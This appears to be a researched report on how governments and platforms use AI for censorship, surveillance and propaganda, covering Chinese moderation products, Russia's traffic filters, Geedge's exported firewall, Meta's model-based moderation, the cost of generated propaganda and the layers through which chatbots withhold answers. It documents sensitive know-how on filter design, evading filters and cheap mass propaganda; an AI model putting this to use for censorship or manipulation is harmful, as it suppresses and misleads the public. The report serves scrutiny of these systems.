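Some evidence supports Edwards. *Normalization of Censorship* (Zirui Yang, 2025) finds that broad censorship comes to seem normal. *Precarious But Active* (2026) describes a writer of Chinese fan fiction who had already censored their own work when a platform blocked a 4,000-word story. Splitting the story in two did not help, but it went through in three parts. The writer suspected that the algorithm was learning to recognise the story and stopped experimenting for fear of "feeding the AI", which is the kind of caution Edwards predicted.

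But mistakes on this scale are hard to hide. Suppose the software deletes every post it flags and has a false positive rate of 1%. Someone who posts five harmless messages a day then has a 78% chance of losing at least one within a month. At 0.1%, the chance is 14%. These figures assume that errors are random, but in practice they would mostly affect people who write about anything close to a forbidden subject. These could include the owner of a café on the square where protesters meet, or a loyal citizen who praises an anti-corruption campaign. This many unexplained deletions would make it much harder for the government to deny that it was censoring posts, unless the platform downranked them instead.

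Anastasopoulos and Lian think that such errors do political damage, because people learn from them that obedience does not protect them. Their main example is the health code on Chinese phones during the pandemic. A red code could confine people to their homes, often without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Resentment of such controls contributed to the protests that November. But being confined at home is much worse than losing a post, and many people were angry about the lockdowns themselves, so the example is weak evidence of how people would react to an error-prone filter.

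Wrongly removed posts can also cost money. If one in ten of the 999,000 false flags removed an advertisement or shop listing, and each deletion cost the seller $5, sellers would lose about $500,000 a day. That is more than five times the combined cost of the model and the reviewers, although the platform would not pay it. It is only about 3% of the $16.4 million a day that the Brookings formula gives for a blackout in a country with a GDP of $100 billion, so a government choosing between a blackout and the filter would have little economic reason to worry about false positives.

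A government has much more reason to worry about the posts the filter misses, and Edwards's argument does not resolve that worry. People who expect the software to delete too much may keep quiet on an ordinary day, but in a crisis they are angrier and have more to say. Edwards also warned that heavy filtering could drive conversations to channels that are harder to watch. In the protest example above, 500,000 unwanted posts get through each day. A government that fears any one of them could start a march may still decide to turn off the network.

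## China's market for automated censorship

Chinese technology companies already sell censorship systems that combine software with human review. Other Chinese companies buy them because the law holds every platform responsible for what its users post. Officials call this "self-discipline". According to Ryan and colleagues, any company that runs an online platform has to police its users on the authorities' behalf, and users have no formal way to appeal against a removal. The rules are broad. For example, *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that platforms have had to police content that "undermines ethnic unity" since March 2020.

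Platforms risk more by missing a forbidden post than by deleting a harmless one, so they want a lot of filtering at a low price. A large platform can build its own system, but a small forum cannot afford to. This demand is older than language models. Suppliers were already selling filtering software to small sites in 2013, when King and colleagues set up a site of this kind.

Since then the largest platforms have become suppliers too. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, sell moderation tools to smaller companies. The government has encouraged this since 2015, when its internet strategy called on platforms to offer AI services, including content moderation, to others. The government also buys some of the tools.

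### What the products do

| Product | What it examines | What the seller says it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Intelligent Content Security Audit | Posts, chats and user behaviour on Tencent's services | Blocks forbidden material in real time and gives users risk scores |
| Tencent's Tianyu | Text, images, audio and video, on Tencent's services and on those of its customers | Detects content that could break the rules |
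| Baidu's Content Censoring Platform | Text, images, audio, video and live streams | Blocks, slows or queues each item according to a probability score |
| Baidu's Human–Machine Review Platform | Images, text, short videos and long articles that need a person's judgement | Sorts the queue, records decisions and uses them to train the software |
| Eefung's Eagle Eye and Eagle Strike | News sites and social networks | Warns customers about growing topics and helps analysts write reports |

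Suppose someone uploads a video of a crowd outside a town hall to a site that uses both Baidu products. Baidu's models score the pictures, the sound and any text. If the result is doubtful, the software can slow the video's spread or send it to human reviewers, with the riskiest items in a separate queue. Baidu leaves satire, coded speech and anything that depends on context to human reviewers. Other reviewers check a sample of their decisions, and the results are used to retrain the software. A dashboard shows the site's staff which sensitive topics are suddenly attracting posts.

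Baidu and Tencent also score users. Each violation raises a user's risk score, and a higher score brings harsher penalties. Scoring can multiply the effect of the software's mistakes. Suppose that a platform restricts any account with three flagged posts in a month, and that errors are random. Among harmless users who post five times a day, about 19% would reach the limit if the software wrongly flagged 1% of posts, but only about one in 2,000 would if it wrongly flagged 0.1%.

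Some of this monitoring goes beyond public posts. Tencent's system can check nicknames, group chats and internal announcements on workplace software. Baidu says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 fraud and cybercrime cases, but a platform could report a political post in the same way.

Nearly all of these details come from the sellers, who have reason to make their products sound thorough. Eefung, a company in Changsha, says its reporting tool makes analysts more than ten times as efficient. That claim is about how quickly analysts can write reports, not how many unwanted posts the software finds. Sales of moderation software are a poor measure of political censorship, because the same products detect pornography and abusive advertising, which platforms in most countries remove.

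Outside tests are less favorable. The commercial system that Cao, Li and Yue tested did not closely match human censors, and the WeChat filters that Citizen Lab documented in 2016 did not need AI.

### Monitoring for officials

Eefung mainly sells what the Chinese industry calls public opinion monitoring. It collects what people write online and tells customers what might cause trouble. The China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) traces the industry to the brick kiln scandal of 2007, when anger spread online faster than officials could contain it. State media, universities and private companies began selling monitoring services the following year. By 2013 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, expected to earn more than 100 million yuan ($16 million) a year from this work. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) draws on procurement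 records, company websites and leaked documents. It describes an industry that now has ties to the military and intelligence services and runs fake social media accounts.

Local governments made up 57% of the industry's customers in 2013, so complaints about local officials could easily reach those officials' own staff rather than Beijing. Language models could make the monitoring faster and better without changing who receives the results.

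A leaked dataset contains instructions for this kind of monitoring. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*, it is 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 items. The items the China Media Project examined were articles published between about February and December 2024, ranging from state media announcements to opinion pieces on personal accounts.

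Each article comes with the same instruction, which tells a language model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. These include culture and sport, but the instruction gives the highest priority to military matters, social developments and current political affairs. The only specific example in any category is Taiwan's political situation. When the China Media Project gave Baidu's Ernie Bot the instruction and an article, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software can read.

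The model had to sort articles by subject, without having to judge whether they were true or hostile to the government. One article advised families of people whom the Shanghai police had detained without charge. Another, part of a state media campaign, was a cheerful report about Chinese and Indian soldiers getting along at the border. A censor could use the categories to decide what to read first, and an official could also use them to check how well propaganda was doing.

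The dataset is good evidence that someone had prepared a language model to sort news for political monitoring. It does not show who did this or whether anyone deployed the system, and no deletion can be traced to it. The server had links to Baidu, but the China Media Project could not confirm that the data came from Baidu.

This was probably not a complete filter for a large platform, because 133,000 articles over eleven months come to only about 400 a day. The word "annotator" suggests that a language model labels a sample of articles, and a company then trains a smaller, cheaper classifier on the labels. China's state broadcaster reported in early 2025 that machines did about 60% of the country's data labelling, for AI of all kinds. Labelling this dataset would be cheap, since Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could read all of it for about $80 if each article and its instruction came to 2,000 tokens.

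Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions would "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of information control, according to Global Voices. This is a prediction, and no outsider has measured how such a system performs in use.

### Requests to ChatGPT

OpenAI has identified people who appear to be building or selling similar systems, based on their requests to ChatGPT for help. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for social media monitoring tools and to fix the tools' code. The tools ran on other companies' models, so OpenAI could ban the accounts but not switch off the tools. Nover, in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, names Meta's Llama, which developers can download and run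 on their own computers.

Another user wanted project plans and promotional text for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The user said it was for a government client, but OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used it (*PRC-linked abuse*, 2025).

The requests continued in 2026. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts whose prompts used terms common in China's public security system. The users asked ChatGPT to outline software that would collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, download their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave roughly 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it.

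These cases show that people in China want language models for monitoring and expect to find buyers. They are weaker evidence of what the state itself uses. OpenAI sees only what people type into its products, and a competent security agency would do its sensitive work on a model it controls. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the subject because it presents its products as "democratic AI" in contrast to China's. Several of the tools were designed to monitor foreign platforms, where Chinese officials can identify critics but cannot delete their posts.

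### Languages that the software reads badly

A different user asked ChatGPT for a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people they considered dangerous were travelling. Software can do this without understanding Uyghur. Censoring text in Uyghur is harder. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and other large commercial models in China handle minority languages poorly. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans, not all of whom use their group's language. These groups are too small a market, in a country of 1.4 billion people, to justify an expensive model.

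The Chinese state is funding language models for minority languages. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing, which develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory's website describes plans for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". The platform would collect text, pictures, emoticons and videos, identify which topics are spreading and how people feel about them, and issue early warnings. The laboratory also aims to cover countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. These include Turkey and the Central Asian countries, where more than a million Uyghur speakers live.

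Other projects are closer to being used. In June 2025 the Communist Party committee and city government of Lhasa, the capital of Tibet, announced a programme to develop Tibetan-language models for purposes that included "long-term stability". Three months later the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, advertised for a contractor to move a Tibetan-language model onto Huawei servers. The advertisement suggests that a working model existed, but it does not indicate that anyone was using it for censorship.

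Demand for these models probably grew when China's Ethnic Unity Law came into force on 1 July 2026. According to Lopez and Ottinger, Article 31 of the law creates a duty to delete and report material that undermines ethnic unity, and Article 52 directs local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic "risks and hazards". Amnesty International warns in *China* (2026) that the law could further criminalise activities such as promoting minority languages and documenting abuses.

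Lopez and Ottinger argue that the law requires more policing than AI can yet provide. They report that the models they tested still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. But this tests what a chatbot refuses to write, and a censor needs a model that recognises banned content in what other people have written. A model that can write an insult in Kazakh might also recognise one if given a suitable rule. The result suggests that developers put less work into controlling their models in these languages. A test on real Uyghur or Tibetan posts would be more useful.

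Companies still advertise for censors who can read Uyghur and Tibetan. If governments shut down the internet partly because they cannot read posts fast enough, language models are least likely to replace shutdowns in China's minority regions, where the authorities are most worried about unrest. The Ethnic Unity Law may also narrow this language gap by making Mandarin the basic language of teaching. If more people write in Chinese, ordinary Chinese software can read more of their posts.

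### Censors' jobs and the cost of the system

Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the online censorship in China. Yet companies are still hiring people for it. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, the most common pay for a content reviewer was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. Most jobs required little more than a bachelor's degree, basic computer skills and the ability to follow detailed guidelines. Some employers also wanted "political acumen" or a strong sense of which news was sensitive.

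In many of the advertisements, reviewers' duties included helping to improve the software. They report posts that it wrongly flagged or missed, explain new slang and point out coded political references. Managers, who typically earn 10,000 to 20,000 yuan a month, organise this feedback and work with the engineers. The reviewers are therefore helping to automate part of their own job, although new slang and newly forbidden subjects create more work for them.

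Ryan and colleagues also cite research by the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded group that supports internet freedom, which found more than 3,000 staffing companies recruiting and supplying censors in 2025. It is hard to infer the number of censors from this count without knowing how many each company supplies. An average of 20 would mean 60,000 censors, about the same as King and colleagues' estimate for the whole country in 2013, while an average of 100 would mean 300,000. Job advertisements are similarly hard to interpret, because a company cutting its workforce still has to replace people who leave a dull, badly paid job.

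Software could be making most censorship decisions even if the number of censors has not fallen. If software decides 99% of cases but the number of cases has grown a hundredfold, a platform needs as many reviewers as before. Operations that go beyond deleting posts also require many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports referred to campaigns against critics in China and abroad. These campaigns involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own computers. The operators also filed false complaints to get foreign platforms to suspend dissidents' accounts.

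Language models have become so cheap that the cost of checking a single post has almost certainly fallen, but it is much less clear that the whole system costs less. Law writes that nobody knows whether AI has significantly reduced China's spending on "stability maintenance". He cites an estimate of $198.5 billion for 2019, but that was before companies used language models to check posts, so it cannot show a change.

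Even a good figure for 2026 might not answer the question, because censors' wages are such a small part of the total. If software had replaced all 75,000 censors in King and colleagues' highest estimate, and each had earned $840 a month, the saving would be about $756 million a year, or 0.4% of the 2019 figure. Most of that saving would not appear in the government's accounts, because the platforms pay their own censors.

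The Chinese government therefore gains little money from automated censorship. It gains more from wider coverage, since small platforms can now rent filters that only the largest companies used to have. This leaves fewer places for people to go when Weibo or WeChat starts deleting posts about a protest.

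## Automated filtering in Russia, in exported firewalls and on global platforms

Few governments control the platforms their citizens use as firmly as China's does. When people write on foreign services that refuse to cooperate, the state has to filter the traffic between users and those services, and encryption hides the text a language model would need. "AI filtering" of internet traffic therefore usually means another kind of machine learning, which infers the type of connection without access to its contents.

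An encrypted connection still reveals the size and timing of its packets, the small chunks in which data travels. A video arrives mostly as large packets, while a voice call sends small packets in both directions at regular intervals. A classifier can learn such patterns from labelled examples. It may then detect that someone is making a Telegram call, but not whether the callers are planning a protest.

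| What the user opens | What a filter on the network can see | The least it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted web page | Everything, including the text | One page |
| Ordinary encrypted site or app | Its address and usually its name, plus the size and timing of packets | One site or app, or one function such as calls |
| Encrypted site that also hides its name | The hosting company's address, plus size and timing | All sites at that host that hide their names |
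| VPN | The VPN server's address, plus size and timing | One server, or everything that looks like a VPN |

### Telegram in 2018

Russia has the best-documented filter of this kind outside China, and built it after an embarrassing failure. Since 2012 the censorship agency, Roskomnadzor, has kept a register of banned sites. At first, internet providers blocked these sites themselves, using equipment of varying quality and often blocking by IP address. Blocking by address works badly against a service that rents space from a large hosting company, because unrelated services use neighbouring addresses and the banned service can quickly move to a new one.

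Telegram did this when Roskomnadzor tried to block it in 2018. Roskomnadzor responded by blocking millions of addresses that belonged to Amazon and other hosting companies. *Access Denied* (2026), a study by ACF, the opposition group that Alexei Navalny founded, reports that the block disrupted the Microsoft Store and the PlayStation Network. It also broke some internet-connected water boilers, according to Mediazona's *Behind the curtain. A comprehensive guide to Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026). Telegram kept working, and Russia officially lifted the block in 2020.

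Suppose Telegram had been using 50 addresses in a range of 65,536. Blocking the whole range would have cut off 65,486 unrelated addresses, and the block would have failed as soon as Telegram rented 50 addresses elsewhere. A filter that recognised Telegram's traffic could have blocked the app at any address without cutting off the others.

### How the new equipment works

A 2019 law gave Roskomnadzor a filter that can do this. The law requires every internet provider to install equipment called TSPU, a Russian abbreviation for "technical means of countering threats". Roskomnadzor supplies the equipment free. The General Radio Frequency Centre, a state enterprise under Roskomnadzor's authority, runs it remotely. Providers supply space and electricity but cannot switch it off.

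When someone in Kazan opens YouTube, the request passes through a TSPU device on the link between their provider and the wider internet. Fast hardware checks details such as the address and the site's name against the centre's rules, then lets the request through, blocks it or sends it to a slower processor for closer inspection. The processor can reassemble split messages, which helps against tools that spread the site's name across several packets. ACF's engineers have also seen the system hold up a connection while it sends its own request to the destination, then decide what to do based on the reply. The device then passes the traffic on, drops it or slows it by a percentage the centre has chosen. It keeps track of the connection so it can treat later packets the same way.

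China filters much of its traffic at a few points near the border. Russia's networks have too many foreign links for that, so Russia put its devices close to users. Researchers whose work ACF cites found more than a million Russian addresses behind at least one device, and 70% of the devices were within two network steps of the user. Small providers can avoid installing their own device only if they send their traffic through a larger provider that has one. In March 2026 Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun fining providers whose traffic bypassed the equipment. In these cases, Roskomnadzor typically tested whether YouTube would load, then checked whether the device had recorded the visit.

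### What precision changed

The new equipment let Russia suppress services much more selectively. It slowed Twitter across the country in March 2021, and in August 2025 it blocked voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp but not text messages. When Roskomnadzor began restricting Telegram as a whole in February 2026, it could target the app's own traffic and no longer had to block millions of Amazon's addresses. The restrictions still hurt the many soldiers and officials who used Telegram.

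It is also easier for a government to block more when each block causes less collateral damage, so the total damage can still rise. By 2024 volunteers had confirmed blocks on at least 279 news sites in Russia, and by March 2026 Roskomnadzor had blocked 469 VPN services.

The filter is also precise only when it can identify the traffic it is meant to block. In October 2024 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, turned on a feature that hides the site's name from the network. By 5 November Russia was dropping connections to Cloudflare that used the feature, making thousands of websites unreachable. The measure that lets only roughly the first 16 kilobytes of a page load is similarly crude. According to ACF, it targets connections to foreign data centres that Russia considers suspicious, even when the traffic looks like ordinary browsing. VPN servers are often in such data centres,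 so people who disguise their VPN traffic can push the censor back toward blocking by address, as in 2018.

### Russia's machine-learning filter

Machine learning is supposed to recognise disguised traffic without such blunt measures. Roskomnadzor's plan for a 2.27-billion-ruble system became public in January 2026. By November, the agency had built the system and integrated it into the network that controls the TSPU devices, according to a planning document described in Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). The system runs a Russian-made model, which the document does not name, on Roskomnadzor's own infrastructure.

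Antipov (2026) explains in *Нейросеть решила, что вы используете VPN. И попробуйте теперь доказать обратное* that Roskomnadzor's system does not use a large language model. A system like this could use the size and timing of a connection's packets, how long the connection lasts, and how much data goes each way to estimate how likely it is to be using a VPN. This could expose a VPN that has changed its address or disguised its protocol. But Roskomnadzor has not confirmed that its system does this, and it has not published test results or a false positive rate.

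It may be doing something simpler. Leonid Konik, an analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026), says that Roskomnadzor uses a neural network to analyse signatures, the features that identify a type of traffic. He calls this a bare minimum, though good enough for blocking banned websites. Antipov describes an efficient way to organise such work, in which the model studies traffic separately and writes new signatures that the TSPU devices then apply as ordinary rules. The devices would not have to run a model on every connection.

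A telecoms source told the newspaper Kommersant that the devices cannot always handle existing traffic, so blocked sites sometimes become reachable. The government plans to spend about $186 million expanding the system to handle 954 terabits per second by 2030, up from roughly 380 in early 2026.

Officials have been less confident about results than the spending suggests. In October 2026 Kommersant reported a proposal to make VPN blocking 95% effective using AI. The digital ministry replied that the current draft of its national AI plan contained no such target. Govorit Moskva's *«Ъ»: в Минцифры предлагали добиться 95-процентной эффективности блокировки VPN* reported that the traffic-analysis algorithms then in use did not count as AI. The machine-learning system may have entered service in the following weeks, or officials may define AI differently. By late 2026 Russia had a finished system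 connected to its filters, but there was no public evidence that it blocked VPNs any better.

False positives also make up a smaller share of flags when a classifier looks for VPN connections than when it looks for forbidden posts, because VPN use is much more common. Suppose 5% of connections use a VPN, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 83% of its flags would be right. If one post in 1,000 were forbidden, only about 8% of the flags from a post filter with the same error rates would be right.

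A bank employee working from home may use the same VPN software as someone reading banned news, and even a classifier that detected VPN traffic perfectly would flag both. Telling them apart requires information that isn't in the traffic. In spring 2026, Russia's digital ministry told large internet companies to refuse service to VPN users, and in its instructions it proposed a list of approved corporate VPNs. In doubtful cases, companies were to check whether people connected during working hours and compare the location of their phones with nearby mobile base stations.

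The same instructions show how much a government can do without machine learning. A company first compares a visitor's IP address with lists of Russian and banned addresses. Its app then sends one request to a Russian site and another to a foreign one, and compares the replies to see whether a VPN is carrying only the foreign traffic. Mediazona expects these checks to have limited success, partly because apps on iPhones cannot easily detect whether a VPN is on.

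Machine learning is a small part of Russia's spending on filtering. In 2026 Roskomnadzor planned to spend almost 10.2 billion rubles on installing and upgrading TSPU devices, more than four times the cost of the AI system. The draft budget for 2027 to 2029 sets aside nearly 60 billion rubles for the whole filtering system, according to CNews' *На оборудование для блокировок интернета денег не пожалели. Бюджет увеличен вдвое* (2026). Two years earlier, the plan for the same period was 32 billion.

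A language model could be more useful for another of Roskomnadzor's jobs, choosing what to ban. In 2024 Kommersant reported that the agency planned to use AI to maintain its register of banned information. Encryption wouldn't stop a model from reading public web pages, since anyone can open them. But if the model found a forbidden page, the TSPU devices would usually have to block the whole site.

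Despite this equipment, Russia still shuts down mobile internet across whole regions, and it cut service in central Moscow for nearly three weeks in March 2026.

### A firewall for sale

Governments that cannot build such a system can buy filtering equipment from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018. Its founders include Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall. On 11 September 2025 an activist group published 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge and a related research laboratory, including source code, project records and details of customers' installations.

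*The Internet Coup* (2025) is based on more than 100,000 of the leaked documents, which the research group InterSecLab spent nine months indexing and translating. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool, the files contain delivery schedules and discussions with government clients in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country the documents do not name. Buying from Geedge also gives these governments access to more than ten years of work by the Chinese laboratory, so they need far fewer engineers of their own.

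Geedge's main product, Tiangou Secure Gateway, can apply separate rules to each region of a country. To restrict a particular service, it can look up the site's name or use machine learning to classify the traffic. It can also send its own requests to a suspicious server to find out whether it is a VPN. It monitors individual mobile subscribers in real time, so a government could find out who in a town is using a banned tool and have the police visit them.

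The same equipment can impose a blackout. The operator of a gateway in the path of a region's traffic can set it to let through only approved sites, or nothing at all. A government that buys this equipment for selective censorship therefore also gains a more convenient way to shut down the internet.

According to one leaked document, the software on a mobile network in the Chinese city of Quanzhou had a whitelist of approved sites and rules against gambling sites, fraudulent apps and software that Geedge associated with prostitution. It could also intercept downloads of Android apps. These interceptions may have supplied apps to a Geedge program that takes VPN apps apart to find their servers and characteristic traffic.

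In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) searched the whole leak for website names to find out which sites governments block. They found 6,915,266 that led to a real address and tested them from China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria, trying each name 25 times in case the blocking was intermittent.

| Country | Blocked names from the leak |
|---|---|
| China | 218,339 |
| Pakistan | 113,796 |
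| Myanmar | 3,131 |
| Algeria | 299 |

Almost 94% of the blocked names (298,955) were missing from both of the standard lists that researchers use to measure censorship. Outsiders who rely on those lists could therefore miss much of what a government blocks.

These numbers are weaker evidence of political censorship than they appear. One file of adult sites accounts for 24,219 of the blocked names, and a single website can have many names. The leak rarely includes customers' blocklists, because Geedge treated them as confidential. A name could be in the files only because Geedge's equipment had seen someone visit it. The tests also cannot show whose equipment did the blocking, and the leak does not identify Algeria as a customer.

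Outside China, Sheffey and colleagues tested for blocking by site name, which a filter can do with a simple list. Their results are good evidence that governments block sites on a large scale, but do not show how well Geedge's machine-learning classifiers work.

### Government orders to platforms

Software on the platforms themselves can read the posts. Outside China, companies remove some posts because of a government order or a legal duty and others by their own choice, and the person whose post disappears may not be able to tell which.

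Some of the clearest orders are to remove whole apps. Apple removes VPN apps from its Russian store almost every month at Roskomnadzor's demand. By April 2026 the monitoring project Apple Censorship had recorded 761 missing apps in the store's "Utilities" category, which includes VPNs. Apple said in 2024 that if it refused lawful orders it might have to stop running the store in Russia. On the eve of the September 2021 election, Apple and Google also removed, under government pressure, an app made by Navalny's team that told Russians which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. None of these removals needed AI, because the government only had to persuade Apple and Google to remove the apps.

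Individual posts are far more numerous, and some laws encourage companies to find them with software. The 2023 edition of Freedom House's annual survey, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, found that more than 20 of 70 countries had laws requiring or encouraging platforms to use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech that the authorities disliked. Freedom House made this count before Meta began handing much of its review work to language models.

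Democracies have such laws too. Under India's 2021 rules, the largest online platforms must try to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, as well as exact copies of material they have already removed on the orders of a court or the government. An order against one post can therefore lead to a standing filter against every copy. A filter for exact copies needs only digital fingerprints, but a language model could extend it to posts that make the same point in other words.

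The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives platforms one hour to obey a removal order. It bars authorities from requiring platforms to use automated tools, but the deadline gives companies a reason to automate part of the work, because an order may arrive in the middle of the night.

### Meta's choice

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of the moderation of Facebook and Instagram over the next few years, and that the company would rely less on outside contractors. The decision did not result from a government order. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. The announcement focused on scams, drug sales and other crimes. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made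 over 60% fewer mistakes.

Language models have taken over roughly half of the review requests at Meta that used to go to people, and the company wants them to handle more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The newspaper expects the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says that its models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations.

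Employees told the Financial Times that the models still delete or hide harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta rejects the criticism.

Both sides could be right. If people make 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, a model with 13% fewer errors makes 87. But if the model is so cheap that Meta uses it to make twice as many decisions, the errors rise to 174. A model may also repeat a mistake more consistently than people do. A thousand reviewers will interpret the same political joke differently, and some will let it through, whereas one model may remove nearly every copy within minutes. Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions, so they may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes.

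*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes "skeleton teams" after layoffs that cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds. Employees said the moderation software handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and quickly removes legitimate posts, while users have few ways to appeal. Some also said an opaque system makes it easier to hide the reasons for a controversial decision. Meta denies political bias and says users can appeal.

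The same article reports that the group Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. The rise coincided with the new AI systems, but that is weak evidence that they caused it, because more people may have reported their cases to the group and Meta was cutting staff at the same time.

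Language coverage matters most for countries where Meta has moderated badly. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, an international network that campaigns for digital rights, warns that cuts to Meta's safety teams could let online abuse turn into violence in the region. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and can quickly learn regional code words and slang. If that is true, they could catch incitement that Meta used to miss. They would also be able to find political criticism in most of those languages.

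Meta's rules on what users may post did not change with the new systems, and the employees' warnings are about mistakes and hidden decisions rather than government orders. But a government that can put legal pressure on Meta could now demand a new rule, and Meta's models could apply it to every post in the country even if the company lacks staff who read the local language. Russia would gain little from this because it has already blocked Facebook and Instagram. The governments best placed to make such demands are those that still allow Meta's platforms and can threaten the company with fines or a ban.

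## Generated propaganda and chatbots that withhold political answers

Governments can use language models to write propaganda as well as to find posts to censor. China was flooding social media with posts written by people long before these models existed. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year.

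The researchers started from leaked emails sent to and from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southeastern China, in 2013 and 2014. Commenters had emailed the office to report the posts they wrote, which gave the researchers nearly 44,000 posts that were certainly fabricated. Almost all the commenters worked for government agencies. About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and very few argued with the government's critics. Many came in bursts, including one after a bombing at a railway station in Urumqi in 2014.

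To find out whether other places did the same, the researchers looked for similar accounts elsewhere in China and messaged their owners to ask whether they had experience guiding opinion online. Nearly 60% of the known Zhanggong commenters who replied said yes, as did about the same share of the suspected commenters elsewhere. The national estimate scales up Zhanggong's output, so its accuracy depends on how typical the district was. Just over half the posts appeared on government websites. The rest made up about one in 178 posts on commercial social media.

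### Cheap writing and scarce readers

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a language model saves a propagandist money. In his model, a person still checks what the software writes, because some of it is unusable. In simplified form, the cost of each usable post is:

(hourly wage × review time + cost of running the model) ÷ share of outputs that are usable

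Without a model, a post costs the hourly wage multiplied by the time it takes to write. Suppose a commenter earns $8 an hour and needs six minutes to write a post but only 90 seconds to check one. Writing a post then costs 80 cents, and checking one costs 20 cents. If 75% of the model's posts are usable, each usable one costs about 27 cents, a saving of two-thirds. The model saves money as long as more than a quarter of its posts are usable. Musser similarly estimates a break-even point of roughly 25% and savings of up to 70% for a very reliable model.

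Nearly all of the 27 cents pays for the reviewer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $2.50 per million output tokens, so generating a 100-token post costs a fortieth of a cent, and generating 448 million of them costs about $112,000. A government that wants to distract people rather than persuade them could skip most of the checking, because a badly written poem about spring does it little harm. But some posts might then mention the event the government wants people to ignore.

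Evidence from a real campaign supports Musser on volume. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a website with ties to Russia that began using a language model in 2023. The site's output more than doubled, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. This does not mean that more people read them, however. OpenAI's investigators said in June 2025 that the influence operations they had caught using ChatGPT did not generally get more engagement as a result. The operation linked to Chinese law enforcement that OpenAI described in 2026 still needed a large staff, even with its own AI models.

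Distribution, rather than writing, limits propaganda abroad, because foreign platforms remove fake accounts and users choose whom to follow. Distribution is less of a problem at home, where a government that controls a platform can make it keep the fake accounts and show their posts to more people. If King, Pan and Roberts are right that the government fabricated one in 178 posts on China's commercial platforms, matching every genuine post there with a fabricated one would have taken about 37.5 billion posts a year. A model could write those for about $9.4 million at today's prices. The bigger obstacle would be that people stop using a site where half the posts are filler.

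Chatbots already have readers, because people come to them with questions. They may also be more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which talking with a model changed people's political views more than reading a short message did. A government that can influence a popular chatbot therefore has less need for fake accounts.

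### How a chatbot comes to withhold an answer

When someone asks a Chinese chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the company that runs it can prevent a full answer at five points.

| Point of control | What the company does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out pages on the subject | An ignorant or one-sided answer |
| Trained refusals | Trains the model on examples in which it declines or changes the subject | An apology or a vague reply |
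| Input filter | Checks the question before the model receives it | An immediate error or stock reply |
| Search filter | Stops the process before or after a web search | A stock reply, sometimes after links appear |
| Output filter | Checks the answer while the model is writing it | An answer that starts and then disappears |

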